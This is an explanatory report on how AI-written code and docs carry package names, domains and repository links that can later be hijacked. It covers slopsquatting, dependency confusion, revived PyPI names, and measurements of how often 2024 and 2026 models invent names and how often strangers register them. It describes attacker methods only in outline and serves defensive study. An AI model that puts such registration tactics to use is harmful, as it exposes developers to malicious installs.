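# AI-written code, configuration and documentation that become unsafe after they are written

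## How a reference can be safe when written and dangerous later

Software depends heavily on parts that its authors did not write. A program names a library, a script on a website or a code repository, and a tool downloads that part when someone installs, builds or runs the program. Language models now write a good deal of this code, along with configuration files and installation instructions, and their output contains many of these names. Some of the names point to nothing. Others point to something that its owner has changed since the model was trained, or will change later. So a text can be harmless when a reviewer reads it and dangerous six months later, even though nobody has edited it.

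An *artifact* here is a piece of code, configuration or documentation that an AI system wrote wholly or in part. A *reference* is a name or address in an artifact that points to something stored elsewhere. To *resolve* a reference is to look it up and fetch whatever it points to at that moment. The result depends on who controls the lookup, which varies with the kind of reference.

### What a lookup returns, and who controls it

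Programmers share code in packages, and a *package registry* is a public store, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which anyone can install a package by name. The manual for pip, Python's installer, gives the example `pip install SomePackage`, where SomePackage is a placeholder name. The command looks up the available versions on PyPI and installs the latest one that satisfies the given constraints. This example has no constraints, so the user gets whatever the project's owner uploaded last. The command also fetches every package that the chosen one needs, so a single name can bring in code from many owners. According to pip's *Secure installs*, installation involves running arbitrary code from the package, and by default pip does not check for remote tampering.

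The internet's directory uses the domain name in a web address to send each request to whichever server the domain's current holder has chosen, and that server returns whatever its operator has put there. Holders rent domains by the year, and a domain whose holder stops paying eventually goes back on sale. When a web page loads a script by address, the visitor's browser fetches and runs it without any install step. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, describe a less obvious case, in which the address belongs to a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of files on servers around the world. Some of these networks serve files straight from npm packages, so the package's owner controls the file even though the domain is reputable.

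A link to a repository on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, contains an account name and a repository name, and the account's holder decides what is there. If the holder renames the account, GitHub redirects the old links. But the old account name becomes free for anyone else to claim, as GitHub's *Username changes* explains, and if the new holder creates a repository with the old repository's name, the redirect stops working. (GitHub's *Username reference* lists exceptions for heavily used repositories.)

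Some version labels can later point to different code. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, reads configuration files that name plugins in the form `user/repo@ref`, where `ref` is a branch, a tag or a commit hash. A branch is a line of development and moves with every new change. A tag is a label that a maintainer attaches to one state of the code, but GitHub's *Secure use* warns that someone who breaks into the repository can move or delete it. A commit hash is a fingerprint of the code's state, so it always refers to the same code. Since October 2025 maintainers have also been able to lock the tags of a release, but Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* points out that a locked tag looks the same in the configuration file as an ordinary one.

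### Fixed text and changing content

The problem fits into a line of notation. Write c(r, t) for the content that reference r delivers at time t, and write c(r, t) = ∅ if there is nothing to deliver. Somebody examines the content at time t₀ and finds it acceptable. Somebody, perhaps a different person or a machine, uses it at time t₁. The examination supports a conclusion about the use only if

c(r, t₁) = c(r, t₀),

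and the artifact alone does not guarantee this, because it contains r and not c. The interval from t₀ to t₁ is the *check-to-use gap*.

Checking that a name refers to the same content at t₁ as it did at t₀ requires something besides the name. The usual choice is a *content hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. The author computes the hash of c(r, t₀) and writes it into the artifact beside the name. At t₁ the installer computes the hash of what it received and stops if the two differ. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same, so a file that was malicious at t₀ still passes the check. The check also can't be used for a name that points to nothing, because there is no file to hash.

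*Pinning* means naming one exact version, or one exact content hash, instead of accepting whatever is current. Pinning to a version number is weaker, because the equation above then depends on the registry's rules. npm never allows a published name and version to be reused, even after the original package has been removed. PyPI bars only the reuse of a file name, so a new file can appear under an old version number. pip's *Repeatable Installs* says that PyPI prevents a package from changing without a new version number, but *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, describes a case where this failed. An author removed a package, and a stranger took over its name and uploaded a file under the old version number. PyPI accepted the file because the original author had published only source code, while the stranger used the ready-built format, which has a different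 file name. A version pin would have accepted the new file too, whereas a hash would have rejected it, at least until someone refreshed the project's recorded hashes and so began a new t₀ with the wrong content.

### Where the target starts, and what makes it dangerous

When a model writes a reference, it may use an *invented name*, a plausible name for something that has never existed (researchers call such names "hallucinated"). Nobody owns the name yet, so whoever registers it first decides what it delivers.

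A reference can also become unsafe when the owner of its target abandons it, leaving a *dangling reference* that someone else may be able to claim. *Revival Hijack*, a 2024 study of PyPI by the security company JFrog, counted more than 22,000 removed packages whose names were open to anyone. Each had once had over 100,000 downloads or been active for over six months. Owners were removing another 309 packages a month on average. The researchers claimed the most downloaded names themselves, put empty packages there, and recorded almost 200,000 downloads in three months. About 178,000 of these were for one name, and JFrog traced them to a plugin for a popular code editor that went on recommending the package after its removal. The total is therefore poor evidence about abandoned packages in general, but fairly good evidence that one automated tool with out-of-date advice can cause many downloads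 from an abandoned name.

In the remaining case, the target exists and is safe when the reference is written, but can change later. Such a *mutable reference* passes any check that its target exists. The owner may publish a bad update, hand the project to someone else or have a password stolen, all without any change to the reference.

The danger of a reference depends first on who can claim or alter its target. In *PEP 763*, a proposal to change PyPI's rules, Woodruff and Challande (2024) compared thirteen registries and found that nine restrict or forbid deletion by owners, while PyPI does not restrict it. Deleting a project on PyPI frees its name, though administrators routinely block the names of packages they remove as malicious. The proposal would have confined most deletions to the first 72 hours after upload. It was withdrawn in September 2025 because such a document seemed the wrong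 place to set usage policy, so the withdrawal isn't evidence about whether deletion is safe. Since January 2025, owners have been able to archive a project instead, which marks it as finished and leaves it installable under its old owner (PyPI, 2025). Control can also pass legitimately to a new person. Under PyPI's *Name retention* policy, a volunteer may receive the name of a project whose owner cannot be reached and has released nothing for a year, among other conditions.

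The risk also grows with time. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile party has a one per cent chance of claiming a given free name in any month. The chance that the name has been claimed after n months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 11 per cent after one year and 30 per cent after three. A constant rate is surely wrong for names that an attacker can predict, since these would be claimed early, but the calculation shows why a forgotten build script or an old installation guide deserves more worry than a script that someone runs once and throws away. People keep using references long after the target has gone. That removed package had been off the index for about two months by the start of 2026, yet CERT.at found more than 1,000 downloads of its last legitimate file after that date, mostly through a command that installs from recorded file addresses.

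The risk also depends on whether the user verifies the content. If every installation checks a hash, content replaced in a hostile takeover causes an error instead of being installed. In a controlled test, JFrog removed its own package, published a different one under the same name from a second account, and ran the ordinary upgrade command. The installer listed the replacement as a newer version and installed it without warning that the owner had changed.

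### The same flaw inside one computer

Security engineers have called this pattern "time-of-check to time-of-use", or TOCTOU, for decades. *CWE-367*, its entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the non-profit MITRE, describes a program that checks the state of a resource before using it, when the state can change in between and invalidate the check.

The entry's clearest example is a program that runs with full administrator rights and edits files on behalf of ordinary users. Before opening a file, the program checks whether the user may write to the file with that name. After the check succeeds but before the program opens the file, an attacker replaces the file with a symbolic link, a small entry that redirects to another file the attacker has no right to touch. The program follows the link and writes to the protected file with its administrator rights. The attack works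 because both steps use the file's name, and nothing guarantees that the name refers to the same file each time. If the program had used a file handle, which refers to the file itself, the swap would have had no effect. A package name corresponds to the file name in this example, and a content hash plays roughly the same role as the file handle.

Only part of MITRE's advice applies to packages and web addresses. Shortening the gap between check and use makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the flaw. A better remedy is to lock the resource before checking it, so that it can't change before it is used. Users of a package or web address can't lock a stranger's account or domain, but they can keep a private copy or record a hash. MITRE also advises not checking before use at all, which at least limits the false sense of security. Attackers also have more time here than with files. Someone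 who attacks a file must win a race that lasts a fraction of a second, while someone who wants an unclaimed package name has until the next installation, which may be months away.

### Earlier attacks on names

Attackers exploited names long before language models wrote any. *Typosquatters* register names that differ slightly from popular ones, hoping that somebody mistypes. Registries now obstruct this. PyPI, for instance, refuses a new name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation or look-alike characters such as "l" and "1". This check does little against an invented name that resembles no existing one. Dangling domains are another old problem. If a site still loads a script from a domain whose holder has let it lapse, whoever registers the domain next can change the script.

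The security researcher Alex Birsan made *dependency confusion* public in February 2021. Large companies keep internal packages on private registries and often configure their installers to check a public registry as well. Birsan found the names of some internal packages and published his own packages under those names on the public registries, with higher version numbers. The companies then installed and ran his code in place of their own, according to Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, reports that this happened at more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and that they paid Birsan over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, drew attention to the pip option that caused the problem in Python, which searches public and private registries together and takes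 the highest version number. The pip manual now describes that use of the option as unsafe.

The companies' configuration files were correct, and the owners of the internal packages still controlled them. Birsan changed c(r, t) by adding a second candidate to the lookup, even though nobody had abandoned anything. The case shows that to know who controls a reference, one has to know every place the tool will search.

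### One name on five dates

The usefulness of a check depends on when it is done. Suppose a developer asks a model for a script that converts a file format, and the model supplies the script with a list of packages to install. One line of the list reads `SomePackage`, with no version or hash, and no package of that name exists.

| Date | Event | Under that name on the registry | A check that would catch it |
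|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | The model writes the line | Nothing | Looking up the name |
| 4 March | A colleague reviews the script | Nothing | The same lookup, or a trial installation, which fails |
| 5 March | The team merges the script into its project | Nothing | A rule that every package needs a recorded hash |
| 20 March | A stranger registers the name | The stranger's package | A scheduled repeat of the lookup, which shows that an absent name is now present |
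| 14 May | An automated build installs the package | The stranger's package | Refusing any package without a recorded hash, or comparing the package's first upload date with the date of the line |

The simplest check is to look up the package, but the result becomes misleading over time. In early March the lookup finds nothing, and a careful reviewer removes the line. On 14 May the same lookup finds a package, and the line appears to be in order. A scan for known vulnerabilities would not have helped on 4 March, because there was no code to scan. The events of 20 March change no files in the project, so nobody asks a reviewer to look again.

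The team would often notice the problem in March, because the script would not run. But if the line is in a setup guide, or in a list of optional packages that the tests never install, nobody may try it for weeks. Reading the stranger's code on 20 March might not reveal the danger either. In the real takeover that JFrog documented in 2024, the new owner first published a copy of the original code and added the malicious part about two weeks later.

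The table would look different if an honest owner had published the package years before and deleted it on 10 March. Every lookup in the first week of March would have succeeded, and so would the trial installation. A hash recorded on 5 March would still have stopped the installation on 14 May.

### What changes when a model does the writing

None of the mechanisms above requires AI, but AI increases the number of references. Each generated script or configuration file carries its own, and the more references a model produces, the less time a person has to check each one. The references are also of many kinds. Li and Gao gave 439,138 prompts to four models and found all eleven kinds of weakness they looked for in the answers, including invented packages, web domains, GitHub accounts and build plugins. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, which are all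 old now, so the study is better evidence that these errors occur than of how often current models make them.

Models also repeat many of the package names they invent. Nesbitt cites 2025 work by Spracklen and colleagues in which 43 per cent of invented names came back consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt. An attacker can therefore learn which names to expect and register them, a practice called slopsquatting. Li and Gao observe that a model often also supplies function calls and parameters for the invented component, which make it look as if somebody has used it.

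The check-to-use gap may open before the artifact exists. A model without access to the live registry relies on its training data, which is a snapshot of the web, so it may recommend a package that has since disappeared or a repository that has moved. In the notation above, the model's t₀ is the date of the snapshot. A developer who treats the recommendation as a fresh check is relying on information that may be a year old or more.

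A package may also now be installed without anyone considering its name first. A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands, including install commands. It can invent a package name and try to install it within a minute, or follow a setup guide that another model wrote months earlier. Content can also change within a single task, between an agent's own check and its next step. Nesbitt argues that a developer who types a package's name is at least asserting that they know which one they want, and that nobody makes that assertion when a model supplies the name. He also worries that a model might reproduce the name of a company's internal package from leaked code in its training data, which would give an attacker the names that Birsan had to search for by hand. He calls this speculative, and in December 2025 he knew of no documented case.

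## Package names that models invent

A language model writes a package name the way it writes everything else, by adding one likely piece of text after another. It does not look the name up unless it has a search tool. The name is usually real, because popular packages appear often in the training data. But sometimes the most likely text is an invented name that suits the task and follows the registry's naming conventions.

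### From a warning in 2023 to a name in 2025

*Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) describes an early test by the security company Vulcan Cyber. Lanyado put popular how-to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to GPT-3.5, asked for more packages after each answer, and checked whether the packages in the install commands existed. GPT-3.5 recommended at least one package that nobody had published for more than 40 of 201 questions about JavaScript and more than 80 of 227 about Python. Asking for more packages probably raised both figures, because the model had already given the obvious answers. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of the invented names. In a second conversation, ChatGPT answered the same question with the same name, which now led to Lanyado's package.

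Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* repeated the test in March 2024 with 47,803 questions, five programming languages and four models. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 22.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 64.5 per cent for Google's Gemini Pro. An attacker could not have used all of the invented names. In Go, a package name is an address, and many of the invented addresses were on domains or accounts that somebody already held. The .NET registry reserves certain prefixes, such as Microsoft's, for their owners.

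Lanyado called the technique "AI package hallucination". Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the shorter name "slopsquatting", from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", in April 2025, after Nesbitt remarked to him that the practice needed a good name. They were discussing registries' logs of failed lookups, which list nonexistent packages that people tried to install. An attacker could use these logs to choose which names to register. Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon, and *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025), an article for the security company Socket, brought it to a wider audience the same month.

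### The 2024 models

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues carried out the first large study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and Llama 2, an open model, wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

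Code alone doesn't show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected names in three ways. They read the install commands in the output, asked the model that wrote each sample which packages the sample required, and gave the model the original task and asked which packages would help. They then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm from 10 January 2024.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7 per cent) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2 per cent for the three commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7 per cent for the open models. CodeLlama 7B invented 26 per cent of its Python packages and 36 per cent of its JavaScript packages, while GPT-4 Turbo invented about 4 per cent in each language. All these models are now obsolete, and the "one in five" figure that people quote today is an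 average dominated by small open models from 2023 and early 2024.

The 43 per cent that Nesbitt cites for recurring names comes from a test by Spracklen and colleagues. They took 500 prompts that had already led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the original names, 43 per cent came back all ten times and 39 per cent never came back. The test used four models and only Python. It may also overstate how often names recur in ordinary use. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and if the rerun kept that setting, the setting explains some of the repetition. Lanyado had asked 20 package questions 100 times each and reported repetition of 14 to 24 per cent, depending on the model. Even the lowest of these rates would be enough for an attacker, who can ask as often as necessary.

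### Why models invent names and repeat them

Spracklen and colleagues tried up to ten settings per model that prevented it from choosing unlikely words, and the rate of invented package names rose slightly. So an invented name is often the model's most likely answer rather than a random slip, which also explains why the same name recurs. Randomness adds further inventions, and at the highest temperature GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8 per cent.

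It is harder to explain why a nonexistent name should be the most likely one. Old training data explains very few of the invented names. Lanyado had suggested that it leads models to recommend packages that have since disappeared, but only 133 of the 76,489 distinct names that the models invented in the Python tests belonged to packages that were on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and gone by January 2024. Confusion between languages explains more, since 8.7 per cent of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. Misspelling explains some too, but only 13.4 per cent of the names were within two characters of a real one, and nearly half were at least six characters away. The models also invented names about 10 per cent more often for topics that had become popular in the previous year, about which they had read less.

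Most inventions therefore seem to be new combinations of familiar parts. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests two ways different companies' models could invent the same combination. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by a nickname or by the name of one of its modules, and all the companies train on much the same tutorials. Models also apply naming conventions to cases where they don't hold. For example, code for the web framework Ember imports modules with names such as `@ember/service`, and models tell users to install these as separate packages, although Ember ships them inside its main package. Attackers can't exploit this particular mistake, because `@ember` is a scope, a prefix under which only its owner can publish packages on npm. Both suggestions are plausible, but testing them would require the companies' training data.

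When Spracklen and colleagues showed four models package names and asked whether each was valid, three of the models were right more than 75 per cent of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. A lack of knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the errors. It seems that a model can fail to use what it knows about a name while it is writing.

The wording of a request also affects how often models invent package names. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of how the rate varies with the model, the language and the wording, included requests for "five libraries" that do a given task. A model that can name only two real ones may invent the other three. A prompt that already contains a false name raises the rate much more. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) planted fabricated names in prompts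 for eight small open models, and the share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points. For Ruby, the share reached 81 to 95 per cent. The researchers were simulating an attack, but a user who half remembers a package name may do the same thing by accident.

### Telling an invention from a correct name

In the notation of the previous section, a name r is an invention if c(r, t) = ∅ at the moment t when the model writes it. Measuring this requires extracting the names from the output and looking them up, and either step can go wrong.

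Some modules are not in any package registry because they come with the language. Python includes modules such as `os` and `json`, and a checker that looks for them on PyPI wrongly reports them as invented. Djire and colleagues found that this mistake inflated the measured rates of invented names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. It is easy to fix because Python's developers publish a list of the built-in modules.

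Import names are a harder problem. A Python program that uses the Beautiful Soup library contains the line `import bs4`, but the package is named `beautifulsoup4`. The import line looks for a module already on the computer and never contacts a registry, so the code is correct if the user has installed the right package. The library's developer also holds the name `bs4` on PyPI, but for many other libraries nobody has registered the import name. A checker that treats such a name as a package name finds nothing and counts correct code as an invention. Churilov therefore used a public table that maps about 1,157 import names to their packages, and dropped a name if it appeared only in import lines and the table mapped it to a real package. Churilov kept any name that appeared even once in an install command, because the installer fetches whatever is under that exact name. This distinction is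 sound for measurement, but in practice a user whose program stops with a "module not found" error may well type the import name after `pip install`.

A registry lookup also misses invented names that somebody has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small local models and found that half of the names it classed as inventions already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Rates measured this way are therefore too low by an unknown amount, and they fall whenever an attacker registers another invented name.

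### Five models from 2026

The fullest recent measurement is in the fourth version of Churilov's paper, from November 2026. Churilov, an independent researcher, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts, unchanged, to five models between 22 and 28 April 2026. Each model was given 39,969 prompts once, and five answers were lost overall, leaving 199,840. Churilov took the package names from install commands and import lines.

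In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two separate services reported it missing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with when the model wrote the name, so a name registered afterwards still counted as an invention. This had happened to about one per cent of the names. Churilov set the plan for these checks in advance and published it with a log of 20 deviations, though only Churilov's own records establish the dates.

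| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Same, Python | Same, JavaScript | Generations with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

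All five rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 per cent on Python in 2024 and that year's commercial average of 5.2 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, is in the middle of the group, whereas the best open model of 2024 invented over 13 per cent of its Python packages. So the best open models had caught up by April 2026, while the commercial ones had hardly changed. The comparison is inexact because the earlier study mostly asked models to list packages and the later one took names from the code. This may make little difference, since 3.77 per cent of the packages in install commands in GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 Python output were invented, close to its overall rate.

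Every model invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. In 2024 the average rate was higher for JavaScript, at 21.3 per cent, than for Python, at 15.8 per cent. Churilov thinks that Python's mixture of naming styles gives models more ways to build a wrong name, and points out that the gap remains after import names are removed. But the table of import names covers only the common ones, so rarer mismatches between import and package names still count as inventions. These mismatches affect Python far more, because a JavaScript import normally uses the package's own name. Some of the gap may therefore be measurement error, and nobody has shown how much.

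The type of prompt made a larger difference than the choice of model. The models invented 2.3 to 3.1 per cent of the packages they mentioned when answering Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8 to 5.4 per cent when answering prompts written by Llama 2. Churilov's conclusion that rates measured on real questions are lower bounds for what users will see doesn't follow, because the Llama 2 prompts describe individual packages, many of them specialised, and may well be harder than ordinary requests.

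Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found a far lower rate of invention with different tasks. They gave six models 189 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems that mostly use well-known libraries. After they matched import names to packages, the rate was close to zero. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented 5.13 per cent of its Python package mentions in Churilov's test. Hillah and colleagues looked only at import lines, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the tasks, so developers may meet invented names rarely when they use popular libraries and often when they ask about obscure software.

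### Mentions, generations and refusals

The table ranks GPT-5.4-mini worst by one measure and best by another. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions.

The rate at which a model invents package names depends on the unit counted, so a headline figure that leaves out the unit is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives two answers. The first names two packages, one of which does not exist, and the second names eight real packages. Only 10 per cent of the mentions are invented, but 50 per cent of the answers contain an invention. Djire and colleagues also compute a per-prompt average, which is the mean of the invented shares in each answer, and here it is 25 per cent.

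The two rates in the table are connected by a simple identity. Write m for the share of mentions that are inventions, k for the average number of package mentions per generation, and a for the average number of invented mentions in a generation that has any. The share of generations with at least one invention is then

g = m × k / a.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the published counts imply that k is about 0.76 and a about 1.17, so 3.63 per cent of mentions corresponds to roughly 2.3 per cent of generations. For GPT-5.4-mini, k is only about 0.49. Nearly a third of its generations were refusals, which here means the model declined or returned no usable code. Refusals contain no packages, so they lower g without making any package name more reliable. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.4-mini's rate per generation from 2.15 to about 3.1 per cent and leaves Claude Haiku 4.5 with the lowest rate of the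 five models, at about 2.4 per cent.

A reviewer checking a model's list of packages should use the rate per mention, since each entry could be wrong. A developer can use the rate per generation to estimate how often a request will produce an invented name. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 2.34 per cent per generation, 30 unrelated requests of this kind have about an even chance of producing at least one invented name (1 − 0.9766³⁰ ≈ 0.51). Requests within one project are related, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

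### Names that all five models invent

The five models invented 2,282 distinct names. On average, 22 per cent of the names invented by either model in a pair were invented by both. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, at 34 per cent, and Churilov could not tell whether they had shared training data or had separately developed similar habits. The 2024 study found even less agreement among its 16 models, with 81 per cent of the invented names each produced by only one model.

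All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5 per cent of the distinct invented names but 42 per cent of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models at once. Finding such names is also cheap, as Churilov estimates the model fees for the whole experiment at about $1,160. Blocking these few names should help defenders too, since it would cover a large part of the invented mentions in this test.

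Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. Some of these are surely misspellings, but a short invented name can also easily be this close to a real one by chance, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. 81 of the 104 are within two characters of a registered name.

Attackers can't register some of the shared names. Four of the npm names are in Ember's scope, and PyPI's rules block others. It matters more to most readers that these names exist than what they are, and the current version of Churilov's paper prints none that an outsider could register.

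### Figures that are out of date

The fourth version of Churilov's paper corrects figures from earlier versions that still circulate. It replaces the rates of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent and the count of 127 names common to all five models, and it withdraws the count of 53 names that an outsider could register without replacing it. The earlier rates appear, for example, in the abstract of a talk at an October 2026 conference of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF (2026)), a month before the correction.

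The earlier versions compared names with fixed lists of packages from 2025, so packages published between the date of the lists and the April 2026 run looked like inventions. They also counted import names as package names. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions. Of these, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The remaining 12 were mostly cases that the checks could not settle. The other models' rates also fell by about a fifth.

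The figure of 127 shared names had another fault. When Churilov went back to the stored data, the old method gave 139 names, 121 for PyPI and 18 for npm. Of the 121 PyPI names, 26 came only from correct import lines, and another seven dropped out for other reasons. Two of the npm names belonged to packages that already existed, which leaves 104 names across PyPI and npm.

The count of 53 registrable names combined two outside reviews of the old list. PyPI's security team judged that 41 of the PyPI names were open to registration, and Socket judged that 12 of the npm names were. The 12 are still on the current list, but PyPI's team did not identify its 41, so it is unknown how many of those remain. Churilov also withdrew an explanation of why Claude Haiku 4.5 invents fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Earlier versions attributed the difference partly to a longer reasoning mode,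 which neither model had used. The difference is still present in these data, but its cause is unknown.

### Other models, and agents that can search

The corrected rates cover five models in one week of April 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. One model's identity is uncertain because DeepSeek's service returned a different version's label during the run. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates too low. Churilov's method also read only the first package in each `pip install` command and skipped requirements files, which list the packages a Python project installs.

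Small open models, which people run on their own computers, remain a separate case. Djire and colleagues chose models of one to eight billion parameters because earlier work had found that smaller models invent more names. In *Names Can Hurt*, too, the rate of invented names closely tracked how strongly a prompt pushed the model towards a false name, and it was low on routine tasks. So far, only a large open model has been shown to have improved since 2024.

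All these studies tested models that answered from memory. A coding agent with web access can look a package up before it writes the name. *Slopsquatting*, a report by Park for the security company Trend Micro, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searches the web and checks documentation as it reasons to confirm that a package is available. This should remove many invented names, especially the stable ones that a model repeats with confidence, since a search returns nothing for them until somebody registers the name. The report also compares coding agents with plain models, but nobody has tested agents on the scale of Churilov's study, so it is much less certain how many invented names these checks remove.

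Agents may also have fewer occasions to invent a package than the rates above suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3 per cent of the changes that coding agents proposed to existing projects added a new package (2.8 per cent for Python). Most work on an existing program uses the packages that are already there. But a proposed change records only the packages the agent kept. If the agent tried to install three and discarded two, the change shows one, although all three could have run code during installation.

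## How often invented names are later registered

An invented name does no harm until somebody registers it, so the danger depends on how many of these names people register, how soon, and what they publish under them. Churilov measured this for the 2,282 names from the April 2026 run, and a mistake made it possible to test whether making such names public leads people to register them sooner.

### A list published by accident

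On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent the names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, in confidence. The next day Churilov uploaded the list by mistake to the study's public repository, and an open archive stored a copy. Churilov noticed the mistake on 23 July, but the list stayed in the repository's history and in the archive until 7 November. A stranger's copy of the repository still contains it. A few of the names also appeared in the first two versions of the paper. The remaining invented names never became public, so they can serve as a comparison group.

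Churilov *preregistered* the study, writing down the groups, the outcome and the main test before checking any registry. Preregistration stops a researcher from choosing the comparison after seeing which one gives a result. Churilov added some rules for awkward cases after the first registry checks, but before seeing any result by group.

The accident exposed only names that all five models invent, so the published names were not a random sample. Churilov therefore compared them with 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models invent. Churilov sorted both groups into categories by length and by how often the models produced each name, and the main test used only categories that contained names from both groups. This left 87 published and 101 unpublished names. Follow-up began on 30 April for most names. For those printed in the paper, it began when the relevant version appeared,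 on 16 May or 11 June.

| Names | Number | Registered by 7 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published, printed in the paper | 13 | 1 |
| Published, only in the list | 91 | 0 |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 |
| Main test: published | 87 | 0 |
| Main test: unpublished | 101 | 2 |

### What the comparison could detect

The main test, Fisher's exact test, found no effect of publication (p = 0.50). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would divide the registrations at least this unevenly. If the only two registrations fell at random among the 188 names, both would land in the unpublished group 29 per cent of the time and both in the published group 21 per cent of the time, which adds up to 50 per cent.

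The groups were too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. If one per cent of unpublished names are registered, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if publication raised the rate to about 10.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points, rules out a large increase but not a tripling from one to three per cent, which could reflect greater interest from attackers.

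Few people saw the published list, which also limits the result. The archive copy had 20 downloads, and one person copied the repository. The result is therefore weak evidence about names printed in a widely read article. Only one published name was later registered. It was one of the 13 in the paper, and somebody registered it 47 days after it appeared there. A single registration would fall among those 13 by chance one time in eight, and the registered package contained no code.

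### Twenty-five registrations in six months

People registered 25 of the 2,282 names in about six months. The rate was 1.0 per cent for published names and 1.1 per cent for unpublished ones. Twenty-two of the registered names were on PyPI and three were on npm.

For the unpublished names, the median time from 30 April to registration was 89 days, with a range of 13 to 153. The whole period lasted 191 days, so registrations at a steady pace would have had a median of about 95 days. The 89-day median therefore shouldn't be read as the time an attacker needs to react. The names appear to have been registered steadily, at roughly 0.17 per cent a month. If that pace continued, about 2 per cent would be registered after a year and 6 per cent after three years, though six months of data are limited evidence for such a projection.

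Churilov classified the registrations from the registries' own records and opened only one package, the empty one from the paper. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name. One npm package had carried malware, and npm had already replaced it with a placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22 published packages.

The 1.1 per cent applies to names that were still free in April 2026, almost three years after Lanyado's first public warning. By then, the most obvious invented names could already have been registered, and Churilov's method would have counted those packages as real. *Names Can Hurt* found that half of the supposedly invented names already existed on PyPI, but this does not reliably show how many invented names had been taken. The study's classifier relied on suspicious metadata, and at least one of the names it flagged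 belongs to a Mozilla project. The study also did not establish whether the packages appeared before or after models began to suggest their names.

### Which names an outsider can register

A package name may be unavailable even if a lookup finds no package. According to PyPI's help page, as quoted in a forum discussion of *PEP 752*, PyPI may refuse a name because it clashes with a module that comes with Python, it resembles an existing project too closely, the administrators have prohibited it, or somebody has reserved it without publishing anything. Participants in another thread, *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, found that PyPI's public interface did not show whether a name was prohibited.

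These rules can also block honest users. In *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, a developer describes persuading the owner of a dormant project to delete it to free up its name. PyPI then refused the name because it was too similar to a third project's. An administrator explained that deleted names generally become available but are still subject to the similarity filter. The administrator then released the name manually.

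Outsiders can register at most 53 of the 104 shared names. Socket judged 12 of the npm names available, and at most 41 of the 88 PyPI names are open, because PyPI's security team counted 41 open names on the longer original list.

A stranger could never have registered about half of the names in the published group, which affects how to read both the experiment and the 1.1 per cent figure. If only half of all 2,282 names were open to registration, the rate among those would be 2.2 per cent. The true share of open names is unknown. It may well be higher among the less common names, because so many of the shared ones differ from a real name by one character.

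### Names that once carried malware

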